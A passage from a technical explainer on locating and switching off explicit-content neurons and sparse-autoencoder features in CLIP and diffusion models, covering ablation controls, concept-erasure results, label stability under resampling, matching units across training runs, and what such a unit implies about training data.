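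Replacing the activation with its average avoids this problem, but the average depends on the images used. Suppose a unit averages 0.2 on harmless images and 8 on explicit ones. If one web image in a thousand is explicit, the unit's average over web images is about 0.21. Over a probing set with equal numbers of each, the average is 4.1, and using that value would put the unit halfway to its average explicit activation on every harmless image. The average over harmless images alone is safer.

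The effect of switching a unit off also depends on its layer. An early unit feeds many later ones, so removing a unit for skin tones may damage the recognition of hands and faces as well as nudity. A late unit's effect is easier to predict because fewer computations depend on it. Unit 1543's layer feeds CLIP's similarity score roughly linearly, so someone could calculate how much removing the unit should lower the score for sexual captions and compare that with the measured drop. A clear effect in one layer doesn't show that the concept originates there, because the layer may only pass it on.

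Removing almost any unit changes something, so researchers need to compare the suspected unit with others. These controls should come from the same layer and be about as active on the explicit images, since switching off a unit that is already silent does nothing. If K of N randomly chosen controls cause at least as large a loss as the suspected unit, then

p = (K + 1) / (N + 1)

is the probability of ranking this high if the suspected unit were no different from the controls. With 99 controls, none of which matches the suspected unit, p is 0.01. A team that removes 20 units at once should compare them with random groups of 20.

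Each run also has to measure the damage to the model's other abilities. For a recognition model, this means testing ordinary images and hard negatives alongside the explicit ones. For a generator, researchers can use the same prompts and starting noise before and after the change, then count how many pictures show nudity, how many still show a person, and how many still match their prompt.

### No effect, or a large one

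If switching off a unit changes nothing, the model may not use the unit, or other units may carry the same concept. In the earlier example of a concept spread evenly over 100 units, removing one unit leaves the AUROC of their sum at 0.998, and removing 50 still leaves it at 0.977. Switching the units off one at a time would show almost no effect, although together they carry the concept.

Removing larger and larger groups of units helps distinguish the two explanations. If the model relies on these units jointly, the loss should grow faster than with random groups of the same size. Researchers can also try the same kind of ablation on a concept where they expect a clear effect. If they don't see one there either, the method may be too weak.

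A large effect could mean that the unit represents something broader that explicit pictures depend on, such as people or bare skin. A generator that could no longer draw people would produce no nudes, so the ablation would look perfect if judged only by a count of nude pictures. Switching the unit off may also push the model so far from its normal activations that its pictures become too distorted to contain recognisable nudity.

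### Removing unsafe directions from CLIP

In March 2026, Gentile and colleagues tried to remove harmful concepts from the image side of CLIP ViT-L/14, which uses a vision transformer. Their method, called SITH, removes directions from the weights of attention heads instead of switching off units. Each head applies a matrix W to the information it moves, and singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum:

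W = Σⱼ σⱼ uⱼ vⱼᵀ.

For each j, the head measures how much of its input lies along uⱼ, multiplies that amount by σⱼ and writes the result along vⱼ. Setting σⱼ to zero removes this pathway and leaves the rest of the head unchanged.

Gentile and colleagues described each vⱼ by a few words or phrases whose CLIP vectors roughly add up to it, then used a language model to judge which descriptions were relevant to an edit. They analysed the last four of the model's 24 layers, which contain 4,096 such directions. For the safety test, they removed those linked to unsafe concepts such as nudity and violence.

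The edited model was tested on ViSU, a dataset of paired safe and unsafe images and captions. For each query, the model ranked a mixture of safe and unsafe items. The table shows the percentage of queries for which the matching safe item was in the top ten results.

| Query | Original CLIP | Unsafe directions removed | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe caption | 75.1 | 74.5 | 69.2 |
| Safe image | 77.0 | 77.3 | 73.9 |
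| Unsafe caption | 29.3 | 29.5 | 46.3 |
| Unsafe image | 38.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

The edit caused little damage but also had little effect on unsafe queries, with gains of 0.2 and 1.5 points. Gentile and colleagues call this an improvement, but they report no comparison with randomly chosen directions for this test. Safe-CLIP, which Poppi and colleagues retrained for this purpose, achieved much larger gains. The comparison is rough because Safe-CLIP started from a different CLIP model and learned from ViSU's own training data.

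The method can change CLIP's behaviour in other cases. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, removing directions connected with backgrounds raised accuracy on the hardest group from 47.9% to 70.6%. Removing the same number of directions at random lowered it to 45.1%, averaged over five runs. A weak method therefore probably doesn't explain the near-null result for harmful content. The concept may reach the output through earlier layers, through the feed-forward layers, which SITH doesn't change, or through directions whose descriptions didn't suggest it. The test may also be partly responsible, because ViSU's safe and unsafe captions are so loosely matched that even a model unable to detect harm could struggle to pair them.

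### Neurons in image generators

Most work on switching off harmful content concerns image generators, where the goal is concept erasure: changing the model so that it stops producing a given concept. Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, looked for "concept neurons" in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They compared the original model with a copy that an existing erasure method had fine-tuned, gave both the same prompts, and scored each neuron by

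ρ = average of ( ‖z‖₁ − ‖z̃‖₁ ).

Here z and z̃ are the neuron's activation grids in the original and the fine-tuned model, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in a grid. The five highest-scoring neurons in each layer counted as concept neurons.

This score finds the neurons whose activity fell most during fine-tuning, which may not be the ones that produce the concept. Yang and colleagues caution that a neuron it finds may also control something general, such as colour or material. Partly for this reason, they used an optimiser to choose individual weights to remove instead of switching off whole neurons. Their paper is therefore weak evidence that Stable Diffusion has neurons dedicated to nudity.

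*ConceptPrune* (2024) takes a more direct approach in Stable Diffusion 1.5. It compares activations for prompts that name the concept with activations for reference prompts, using identical starting noise, and then removes neurons from the model's 16 feed-forward layers. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested both this method and their own, which uses SAE features, on three other generators. The table shows the share of pictures in which a classifier found no nudity. It also shows the FID, a statistical distance between two sets of pictures, which they use to measure damage to unrelated content (lower is better).

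| Generator | No nudity, ConceptPrune | FID, ConceptPrune | No nudity, Concept Acupuncturist | FID, Concept Acupuncturist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, four steps | 71.2% | 45.8 | 97.6% | 39.1 |
| SDXL | 100% | 258.8 | 99.2% | 45.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 69.6% | 91.4 | 96.0% | 93.6 |

On SDXL, removing neurons eliminated all detected nudity, but the FID was more than five times that of the other method, so the perfect score may partly reflect ruined images. SAeUron, which suppresses SAE features during generation, had the same problem on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it scored 100% with an FID of 310. Xiahou and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves and may have tuned their own method more carefully.

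Researchers also need to look at the pictures, because classifier results can mislead. With another erasure method, a classifier detected no parachute in 82.8% of pictures that should have shown one, but Xiahou and colleagues saw that many had turned into dense, cartoonish abstractions.

Removing neurons did block nudity more effectively. On three sets of prompts for testing robustness, ConceptPrune let nudity through in 2.8% of cases on average, compared with 8.6% for Concept Acupuncturist and 30.6% for the unedited SDXL-Turbo. Groups of ordinary neurons can therefore control much of a generator's nudity, even if removing them also affects other things, but this is far from showing that a single neuron does so.

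### Erasure with SAE features

The title of *A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one unit is enough to erase a concept. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that identify or suppress SAE features while the generator runs, so the "neuron" is an SAE feature, not a unit of the image generator.

Jiang and colleagues trained their own SAE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They selected features that were strongly and persistently active for prompts describing nudity but not for matched prompts without it. They put these features in groups, each named after the body part where its features were most active. In one experiment, they set groups of features to zero and used NudeNet to count exposed body parts.

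| Features set to zero | Armpits | Bellies | Breasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 132 | 283 |
| Two armpit features | 21 | 90 | 194 |
| One belly feature | 102 | 37 | 250 |
| Three breast features | 38 | 52 | 7 |
| All six | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Switching off each group of features had its largest effect on the body part the group was named after, which is good evidence that the features influence the picture. But switching off the three breast features also removed 67% of the exposed armpits and 61% of the bellies. These features may represent an unclothed upper body, or switching them off may sometimes remove the whole person. Counts of body parts can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the experiment didn't count the remaining people or switch off random features for comparison.

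The paper's main result, a drop from 582 detected body parts to 6 on the I2P prompts, comes from fine-tuning the generator. The training minimises

average of z² over the selected features + λ × average of (z − z₀)² over all other features,

where z is a feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ its activation in the original. The first term pushes the nudity features towards zero, and the second keeps everything else as it was. With λ set to zero, picture quality deteriorated severely, so fine-tuning against a few features does not by itself keep the change confined to them. The count of 582 also overstates how much explicit content there was to remove, because armpits, bellies and feet made up 45% of it.

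Xiahou and colleagues used publicly available SAEs for SDXL-Turbo and found that suppressing one feature, number 4913, could remove nudity. They could not eliminate churches by suppressing any one of the five most active features for that concept. Whether suppressing one feature is enough therefore depends on the concept and on how the SAE divides it among features.

They also suppress features much more strongly than an ordinary ablation does. For nudity, they multiply the top feature's activation by −8, which moves it nine times as far as setting it to zero would. They then fine-tune one block of the generator to reproduce the altered output, so the finished model doesn't need the SAE. The method's success doesn't show that setting the feature to zero would work as well.

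On some prompts, the edited model left out the whole person. Xiahou and colleagues attribute this partly to strong suppression, but mainly to the fact that their method doesn't steer the model towards an alternative such as a clothed figure, so the model may avoid drawing anyone. People still appeared normally for unrelated prompts, which suggests that the edit had not removed people in general. Even so, the feature might represent a whole nude figure and not just the absence of clothes. That would fit its location, since earlier work found that this block controls the overall composition of a picture. The edited model could still produce sexually suggestive pictures, but Xiahou and colleagues stress that they aimed to remove nudity, not all sexual content.

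A method that works on ordinary prompts can still fail on some adversarial ones. In the hardest of Jiang and colleagues' robustness tests, adversarial prompts still produced nudity in 16.1% of cases, down from 98.3% for the original model. More generally, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* that a concept's absence from a model's pictures does not show that the concept is gone from the model.

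### Detecting a concept and controlling it

*EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using the same kind of SAE features in HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model. The team selected nudity features by comparing prompts with and without nudity. The table's nudity rate is based on NudeNet's detections in each frame, and the similarity score measures how closely a video matches the unedited one.

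| Use of the nudity features | Nudity rate | Similarity to the original video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.13 | not applicable |
| Subtract their activations | 51.30 | 62.31 |
| Zero all activations in the places they mark | 6.56 | 53.51 |
| Redirect generation in the places they mark | 7.13 | 65.69 |

Subtracting the features is closest to an ablation, and it removed only about a quarter of the nudity. The features were far more useful for showing where the nudity was. In the last row, Wang and colleagues changed the model's noise prediction to

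ε₁ − s (ε₁ − ε₂) M,

where ε₁ is the prediction for the user's prompt, ε₂ is the prediction for a safe alternative, s sets the strength, and M is 1 in the marked places and 0 elsewhere. If s = 1, the model generates the marked places as if the user had asked for the safe alternative. The features supply the location, and the safe prompt determines what appears there.

In contrast, switching off six features in Jiang and colleagues' experiment reduced detections in three categories from 530 to 7. The two studies used different generators, layers and SAEs, so we can't tell which explains the difference. One possibility is that other parts of the video model still receive the prompt and can restore what the subtraction removed.

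A feature can detect a concept without controlling it, because detection and control depend on different weights. A unit's incoming weights determine when it is active, and its outgoing weights determine what its activity does. An SAE feature's encoder and decoder weights play the same two roles. Even a perfect detector can therefore have a ∂f/∂a close to zero.

Arad and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, measured the two roles separately in Gemma 2, a family of language models. They took the words that each feature's direction most directly promotes and scored how well those words fit the feature's activations (the input score) and its effect on the text the model generates (the output score). Features with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed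 relevant to the concept.

This result may not fully carry over to image models, but there is similar evidence for image generators. Shi and colleagues cite Cassano and colleagues (2026), who found that SAE features could detect concepts but that steering with them directly could produce unusual activations and visible flaws.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features only by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour is not the best way to steer a model. Features whose directions resembled a linear probe's tended to steer about equally well, so adding them may help when an SAE has split a concept into several features. For switching off harmful content, it is therefore better to rank candidates by the effect of removing them than by AUROC, which may put the wrong ones first.

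## Repeating the search with other data, training runs and methods

The tests so far cover one unit in one trained model, found with one set of images and one method. Repeating the search with new images shows whether the label fits the unit in general or only for the original images. Retraining the model shows whether such a unit forms regularly or by accident. A unit might respond to explicit images in every collection and still have no counterpart in the next training run. Changing the method shows how far the result depends on the definition of a match.

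### Resampling the images

Yan and colleagues measure stability with the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate from a single sample how much a result would vary between samples. From a probing set of n images, they draw n images at random with replacement, so some images appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. They rerun the labelling method on the new set and record the highest-scoring concept. They repeat this K times, and a concept's frequency is the share of runs in which it came first.

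The procedure can produce a set of concepts instead of a single label. It starts with the most frequent concept and adds others until together they account for at least t of the K runs.

In this invented example, "nudity", "skin" and "beach" are the candidate labels for one unit. The probing set has 1,000 photographs, the unit is on for 100 of them, and each label is scored by IoU.

| Photographs | Number | Unit on | Labels that apply |
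|---|---|---|---|
| Nudes on a beach | 80 | 64 | nudity, skin, beach |
| Nudes indoors | 20 | 14 | nudity, skin |
| Swimwear on a beach | 30 | 10 | skin, beach |
| Empty beaches | 20 | 4 | beach |
| Everything else | 850 | 8 | none |

The IoU is 78/122 = 0.64 for "nudity", 88/142 = 0.62 for "skin" and 78/152 = 0.51 for "beach", so "nudity" would be the unit's label after a single search. In 100 resamples, "nudity" would have the highest IoU about 73 times, "skin" about 27 times and "beach" almost never. With t = 95, the set would contain both "nudity" and "skin".

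The 30 swimwear photographs cause nearly all the variation between the top two labels, because they are the only images that fit one of these labels but not the other. To determine which label fits better, a team would need more photographs of swimwear. Adding another thousand landscapes that don't activate the unit would change none of the three scores.

Yan and colleagues prove that the concept set is very likely to contain the right concept under two assumptions. The right concept must be among the candidates, and its true score must exceed every other candidate's by at least a margin Δ. This margin gives an upper limit p on the chance that a single run picks the wrong concept. If the concepts in the set came first in 95 of 100 runs, any concept outside it came first at most five times. That is very unlikely for the right concept, since each run picks it with probability at least 1 − p.

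The guarantee is weak for rare concepts. If the score is AUROC, only 50 images show the concept and there are 20,000 candidate words, even p = 0.5 requires a lead of about 0.67, which is more than the 0.5 between guessing and a perfect score. If every concept appeared in half of 50,000 images, a lead of about 0.04 would be enough. The proof also assumes that the runs are independent samples from the population, but they all draw on the same probing set. If that set is unrepresentative, the runs can all be wrong.

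Yan and colleagues applied the bootstrap to Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect. For three image classifiers, the table shows how often the most frequent label came first and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs, averaged over units.

| Classifier | Top label, Network Dissection | Labels needed | Top label, CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
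| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

Neither method is more stable in general. Network Dissection gave very stable labels on the vision transformer and very unstable ones on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design. With CLIP-Dissect, a label other than the usual one ranked first in a third to a half of the runs, so a label from a single run is unreliable.

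Some of this disagreement is unimportant. When Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on probing sets of four sizes, from 100 to 50,000 images, one unit's labels included "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture". A switch between "python" and "reptiles" hardly matters, but it counts as much as a switch to "sculpture". Someone studying a harmful-content unit should therefore group near-synonyms such as "nude" and "naked" before counting, but keep "nudity" and "skin" separate.

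Resampling takes little extra computation because the model has to process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 resamples added only about 30% to the running time.

### Using a different set of images

Resampling cannot reveal a bias that runs through the whole probing set. Suppose every nude in the invented set is on a beach, and the set contains no swimwear or empty beaches. The three labels then apply to exactly the same images and tie in every resample. If the software breaks ties by taking the first word on its list, it picks the same label all 100 times. That label would look perfectly stable in the bootstrap, although nothing in the images favors it over the other two.

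Differences in base rates can have a similar effect. Suppose a second team collects the same images except with ten times as many swimwear photographs, and the unit is again on for a third of those. The IoU for "nudity" falls to 0.37, while the IoU for "skin" is 0.43. "Skin" would now come first in nearly all resamples, even though the unit responds to each kind of photograph as before. The two teams would therefore choose different labels, each stable across resamples of that team's data.

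This problem also occurs with real data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues applied Network Dissection to a scene classifier with two probing sets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Of the 123 units they labelled with both, 60 received very different labels. Unit 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Some of the other units' labels changed only from "plant" to "potted plant".

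A unit might get different labels from two datasets because it is polysemantic and responds to both subjects, such as pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this explanation, but found that the label from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other. They suspect the labels differ because of differences between the datasets, such as how often a concept appears. Dogs, for example, are in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. A low score doesn't fully rule out a second subject, though, because IoU is also low for concepts that rarely appear.

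They also trained linear classifiers for 32 concepts on each dataset and compared their directions. The average AUROC was above 0.85 on both datasets, but the average cosine similarity between a concept's two directions was below 0.1. Both directions can detect the concept well in their own data because each classifier also learns to cancel distracting features in its training images. A high AUROC for a "nudity direction" therefore doesn't mean another team would find the same direction.

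Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing set that resembles the model's training data, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the resemblance for CLIP. Researchers can instead repeat the search with explicit images from several unrelated sources, such as photographs from different websites, drawings and generated pictures, and report the results for each source separately.

In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) found that adding slight random noise to the probing images changed the labels of up to 28% of units in the deeper layers of a scene classifier. Deliberately tampering with fewer than 10% of the images changed more than 80% of the labels. Srivastava and colleagues point out that it is therefore risky for an auditor to rely on a probing set supplied by the model's developer.

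### Keeping only the units that survive deletions

A search can also exclude units whose selection depends on a few images. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) do this for circuits, which are groups of units that are supposed to carry out a task together, such as recognising crocodiles. They delete each image of the concept with probability 0.6, run an existing search method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a unit if the evidence shows that the search selects it in more than 95% of such runs.

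This gives a guarantee against small changes to the data. Each image takes part in 40% of the runs, so adding, removing or replacing one can change the result of at most 40% of them. A unit that the search selects in more than 95% of runs would still appear in more than 55%, a majority. With the settings of the main vision experiments, the guarantee covers one changed image. With 1,000 images per concept, it could cover 59 changes, and the search would still find better circuits than the original method.

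For digital watches, the units that failed the test responded mostly to hands, wrists and other things that appear with watches. A search for nudity might similarly drop a unit that responds to bedrooms. But if every watch in the images were on a wrist, the wrist units would pass, so this method, like the bootstrap, can't distinguish a concept from something that always appears with it in the images.

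Anani and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 40 random seeds for 100 ImageNet classes. Two circuits for the same class had an average overlap (IoU) of 0.973. The seeds changed only which images the procedure deleted, while the trained model and the full set of images stayed the same. With 1,000 deletions per run, an estimated selection rate near 95% has a standard error of only about 0.7 percentage points. The high overlap therefore shows that 1,000 deletions are enough for a repeatable result, but not that a newly trained model would contain the same units.

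At their best accuracy on ImageNet, these circuits included about a third of the channels in a ResNet-101, so a stable circuit for explicit images would not by itself identify a single NSFW neuron.

### Training the model again

Two training runs can use the same data and design and still give different networks, because the weights start from random values and the images arrive in random order. Unit 1543 in one network has no special connection to unit 1543 in another, so researchers have to match units by what they respond to. They show both networks the same images and compute the correlation between the activations of unit i in network A and unit j in network B:

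ρᵢⱼ = average of (aᵢ − mean of aᵢ)(bⱼ − mean of bⱼ) / (sᵢ sⱼ).

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the two units' activations, and sᵢ and sⱼ are their standard deviations. The counterpart of unit i is the unit j with the highest ρᵢⱼ.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared units across four copies of a network similar to AlexNet, trained on ImageNet from different random starts. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. In the first layer, units' correlations with their best match in another copy ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Every convolutional layer had a similar mixture of shared and unshared units. Matching by mutual information, which can also detect nonlinear relationships, gave much the same result.

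Li and colleagues suggest that some rare features form in one network and not in another. They also found that groups of units in different networks often carry the same information but divide it differently among the units. One network might represent faces with six units and another with five, so one of the six would have no good match. Similarly, a model could learn to recognise nudity in every training run but have a "nudity neuron" in only some of them.

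More recent results suggest that clearly interpretable units are the most likely to reappear in other networks. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) compares four vision networks of different designs and finds, for all twelve ordered pairs, that a unit with a higher interpretability score tends to have a closer match in the other network. This is encouraging for a unit as distinctive as 1543, but a tendency across units doesn't guarantee a close match for any particular one.

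### What counts as a match

The best match for a neuron can have a high correlation by chance. With 2,560 unrelated candidates and roughly normal activations, the highest correlation is typically about 3.5/√N for N images, which is 0.35 with 100 images but only 0.016 with 50,000. Researchers can check for chance matches by shuffling one network's inputs, so that the two networks' activations no longer correspond to the same input. When *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applied this check to pairs of language models, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

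Shuffling doesn't show whether individual units match across networks better than other directions do. If two layers contain similar information, a unit in one may correlate fairly well with many directions in the other. A stricter baseline applies a random rotation to the second network's units and uses the best match among the resulting directions.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used such a baseline with five training runs of GPT-2, an early language model. They recorded activations over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave each unit an excess correlation:

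average over the other four models of (best match among units − best match among rotated directions).

Gurnee and colleagues called a unit universal if the excess was above 0.5. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3%) qualified, compared with about 4% in the small model. These units usually had a clear interpretation and were active on only a small share of tokens, as expected of a detector for a specific subject. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary. It is also demanding, so many of the units it excludes may have weaker counterparts.

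The baseline can affect the comparison between models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the best match among rotated directions may improve faster with model size than the best match among real units. The larger model could then have fewer "universal" units only because the study subtracts a larger baseline. They propose using the same baseline for all sizes but have not tested whether this removes the difference.

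*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) notes that a random rotation can produce a direction with either sign, whereas a real unit has only one. Counting only positive correlations therefore puts real units at a disadvantage. Gurnee and colleagues did this, so their percentages may be slightly low. The effect is probably modest, since the choice made only one conclusion in the 2026 paper change, to marginal.

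A match between two finished models also doesn't show when in training the unit settled. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) cites two results on language models that seem to conflict. Nandan and colleagues found that over 80% of universal units in the small GPT-2 persisted between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps. Another team looked for the units most responsible for individual facts and found that the top 1% overlapped by at most 10.2% between distant checkpoints of one run. The studies selected units in different ways, so both can be right. For an image model, it is safer to check a unit again after any further training, even if the model's outputs seem unchanged.

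### Harmful-content units in other CLIP models

The closest evidence for CLIP concerns units for famous people. Donald Trump was the only person with a unit in every model that Goh and colleagues examined. They describe who gets a unit as partly random, though people who appear often in the data and provoke strong reactions are more likely to have one. They suggest that a Hillary Clinton unit would probably have formed if OpenAI had collected the data in 2016 instead of 2019.

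Pornography is common online and people react strongly to it, so by the same reasoning a unit for it might form in most CLIP models. It is harder to predict whether a unit would form for a less common kind of harmful image, such as self-harm. This is only an analogy, and the CLIP comparison didn't isolate the effect of random seeds because the models also differed in size and design. Goh and colleagues found similar units in an earlier model trained with a different objective, so the general kind of unit doesn't depend on CLIP's exact loss.

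No study appears to have repeated the search for a harmful-content unit across training seeds. Doing so would require several models with the same design and data but different random starts. Researchers would run the full search in each model on one set of images and test the top unit on another. They would then match the top units between models, using a rotated layer as the baseline.

The choice of images matters more here than in the studies of general-purpose units. Suppose that two units each separate explicit from harmless images by four standard deviations but otherwise vary independently. If the share of explicit images is q, their correlation is

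16q(1 − q) / (1 + 16q(1 − q)).

The correlation between the two units is 0.80 when the set has equal numbers of explicit and harmless images, but 0.016 when only one image in a thousand is explicit. Matching units on ordinary web photographs would therefore miss a pair that separates explicit from harmless images almost identically. Using a balanced set would find the pair but might overestimate the similarity, because the correlation could be high even if one unit ranked studio photographs highest and the other ranked drawings highest. Computing a second correlation among the explicit images alone would reveal this difference.

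If a neuron has no match in another model, training a probe in each model would help explain why, since a probe can still succeed if the information is there but encoded differently.

The strength of the conclusion depends on the number of runs. If five out of five models have such a unit, the true share of runs that produce one could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Ten out of ten would raise this lower limit to 74%. Training that many CLIP models at full size would be very expensive, so smaller models are the realistic option, though the result might not hold for large ones.

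### Training the sparse autoencoder again

Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can retrain it without retraining the image model. This takes much less compute, but it only tests whether the SAE finds the same features again, not whether the image model would learn the same concepts again.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained from different seeds disagree on most features. Agreement depends strongly on size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in a second run when the SAE had 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The largest SAE also allowed twice as many features to be active at once, so size may not be the only cause.

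A feature without a match in another run may still carry real information. Shi and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that features that rarely match across seeds lie mostly in small subspaces that do recur. Two SAEs may therefore learn features that lie in the same subspace but point in different directions. If nudity occupied such a subspace, one run might learn separate features for photographs and drawings, and the next might learn separate features for partial and full nudity. A description of a feature from the first run would then fit no feature in the second, even though the two SAEs had captured much the same information.

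*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also gives a reason not to dismiss single units. It studies transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, in the language model Gemma 3 4B. Under most training settings, more than half of the features that reappeared after retraining with a new seed corresponded to single units of the model. A transcoder with a million features had only about 22,000 stable ones, close to the 20,480 obtained by counting each of the layer's units twice, once for positive and once for negative activations. If image models behave similarly, an SAE feature that keeps reappearing may often correspond to a unit that a direct search would also have found.

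Xu and colleagues found a nudity detector, feature 4867, in a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on an image generator. Its AUROC of 0.980 on new images is evidence that the finding holds on other data, but doesn't test whether it holds when the SAE is trained with a different random seed. The simplest check would be to train several more SAEs on the same layer with different seeds, pick the best nudity feature in each, and compare the features' scores and directions. Similar scores with different directions would mean that nudity is easy to detect in this layer but has no single natural feature.

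### Changing the method

Different scoring rules can give one unit different labels even on the same images. In the invented example, "nudity" has the highest IoU, but "skin" has higher precision, because 88 of the 100 images that activate the unit show skin and only 78 show nudity. Every nude image also shows skin, so "skin" can never have lower precision than "nudity". Precision alone never ranks a concept above a broader one that includes it, and "person" might score higher than both.

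The result also depends on the direction of the search. Searching for the unit that best matches "nudity" may lead to this unit, but using precision to find the best label for the unit would give "skin". Both results are correct because the two searches answer different questions. A claim to have found a nudity neuron is stronger if the unit and the concept are each other's best match.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) measures the effect of such choices in a language model. It scores units against what is ordinary at each position in a text and compares several definitions of "ordinary". Changing the definition altered the selected units more than drawing new test items did, so a bootstrap, which varies only the test items, would have missed the larger source of variation. Most units still stayed the same under coarser definitions, where the median overlap with the original selection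 was between 0.73 and 0.87.

Agreement between methods is most informative when the methods could have failed in different ways. For unit 1543, the top images, the synthesised image and the matching text all suggested sexual content. The text search used CLIP's text encoder as well as the unit, so it adds evidence that the pictures alone do not. A CLIP-Dissect label or a VITAL image would add less, because CLIP-Dissect relies on CLIP itself and VITAL relies on the top photographs. A test on images that people had labelled without seeing the activations would add more than either.

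Methods that select a few units from a whole layer can also select different units when the data changes. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) retested a claim that a small set of units in language models signals hallucinations (false answers presented as fact). The original method trains a probe with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then treats the remaining units as the hallucination neurons. In the retest, the selected units still predicted hallucinations well, and suppressing them changed accuracy more than suppressing random units did. But no unit was selected for all three sets of questions.

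The paper's explanation is that many units carry overlapping signals and the penalty keeps only a few from each group. A small change in the data can then replace one unit with a similar one. The same could easily happen with CLIP's "erotic" and "toxic" units, which both respond to sexual content. If two searches return different units, the first check is how strongly those units correlate on explicit images. A high correlation would suggest that the searches found the same group, while a low one would suggest that at least one label is wrong or too broad.

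## What a recovered unit allows for inspection and filtering

Someone who has found a unit for explicit images might use it to inspect the model, to filter images, or as evidence about the training data. Each use requires different evidence about the unit. A unit that often responds to harmless images would make a poor filter, but it could still be a sign that the training data contained explicit images.

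### From a unit to the training data

Birhane and colleagues treated unit 1543 as indirect evidence of what was in CLIP's closed training set. Their argument holds only if the unit responds to explicit images in particular, training on that dataset produced it, and such a unit is unlikely to form without explicit images in the data.

A unit's top images support the claim that it detects a particular concept, but the model may not have learned that concept from its latest training data if it started from the weights of an earlier model. In *DORA* (2022), Bykov, Deb and colleagues examined an ImageNet classifier in which one unit detected Latin lettering with an AUROC of 0.84. After they retrained all the weights on chest X-rays, the AUROC was still 0.81, and a unit for Chinese characters also remained. Someone who saw only the finished model might conclude that the X-rays carried Chinese watermarks,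 although the model had learned that unit from ImageNet.

The third premise is the hardest to establish, because a unit might form from other material, such as harmless pictures with sexual captions. Birhane and colleagues found these repeatedly in LAION-400M. CLIP learns to place such a picture close to sexual text, so the sexual strings that match unit 1543 may partly reflect captions. Pictures of sexual words, such as website banners and book covers, could have a similar effect. But neither kind of picture would teach an image encoder what anatomy looks like, so they don't easily explain the unit's synthesised image.

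Exposure to related harmless images is a stronger alternative explanation. A unit could learn to detect bare skin and anatomy from swimwear, medical pictures and paintings of nudes, then respond even more strongly to explicit photographs because they show more of both. This explanation would fit nudity better than sexual acts, which have fewer harmless counterparts.

A direct test would be to train many small models on captioned collections that differ only in whether they contain explicit images, and search each model for such a unit. The results would show how much a unit should change our belief:

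odds after = odds before × P(unit | explicit images) / P(unit | no explicit images).

Suppose such a unit forms in 60% of models trained with explicit images and in 6% of those trained without them. If we thought it 50% likely that a dataset contained explicit images, finding the unit would raise this to 91%. If we thought it 95% likely, as we might for a lightly filtered web collection, finding the unit would raise it only to 99.5%. The evidence is therefore most useful when a developer claims to have removed all explicit material.

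Even then, we could infer little from the unit about how many explicit images there were. In a collection of 400 million pairs, 0.01% is 40,000 images and 1% is 4 million, and either might be enough for a unit to form. The size of the activations doesn't help, because their scale is arbitrary. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its activations become ten times as large and the network's output stays the same. The number of explicit units doesn't help much either, because it also depends on the width of the layer and on how training happened to divide the concept.

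A unit is poor evidence about which particular images were in the training data, because its activation is a single number that countless images can produce. To show that a certain photograph was included, researchers would have to compare the model's response to it with responses to similar photographs that they know were not. Birhane and colleagues point out that large networks can memorise an example that occurs only once, but a unit that responds to a whole category is not evidence that this happened. The unit also can't show whether the people in the training images consented, because consent is not visible in an image.

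### Searching a model without knowing what to look for

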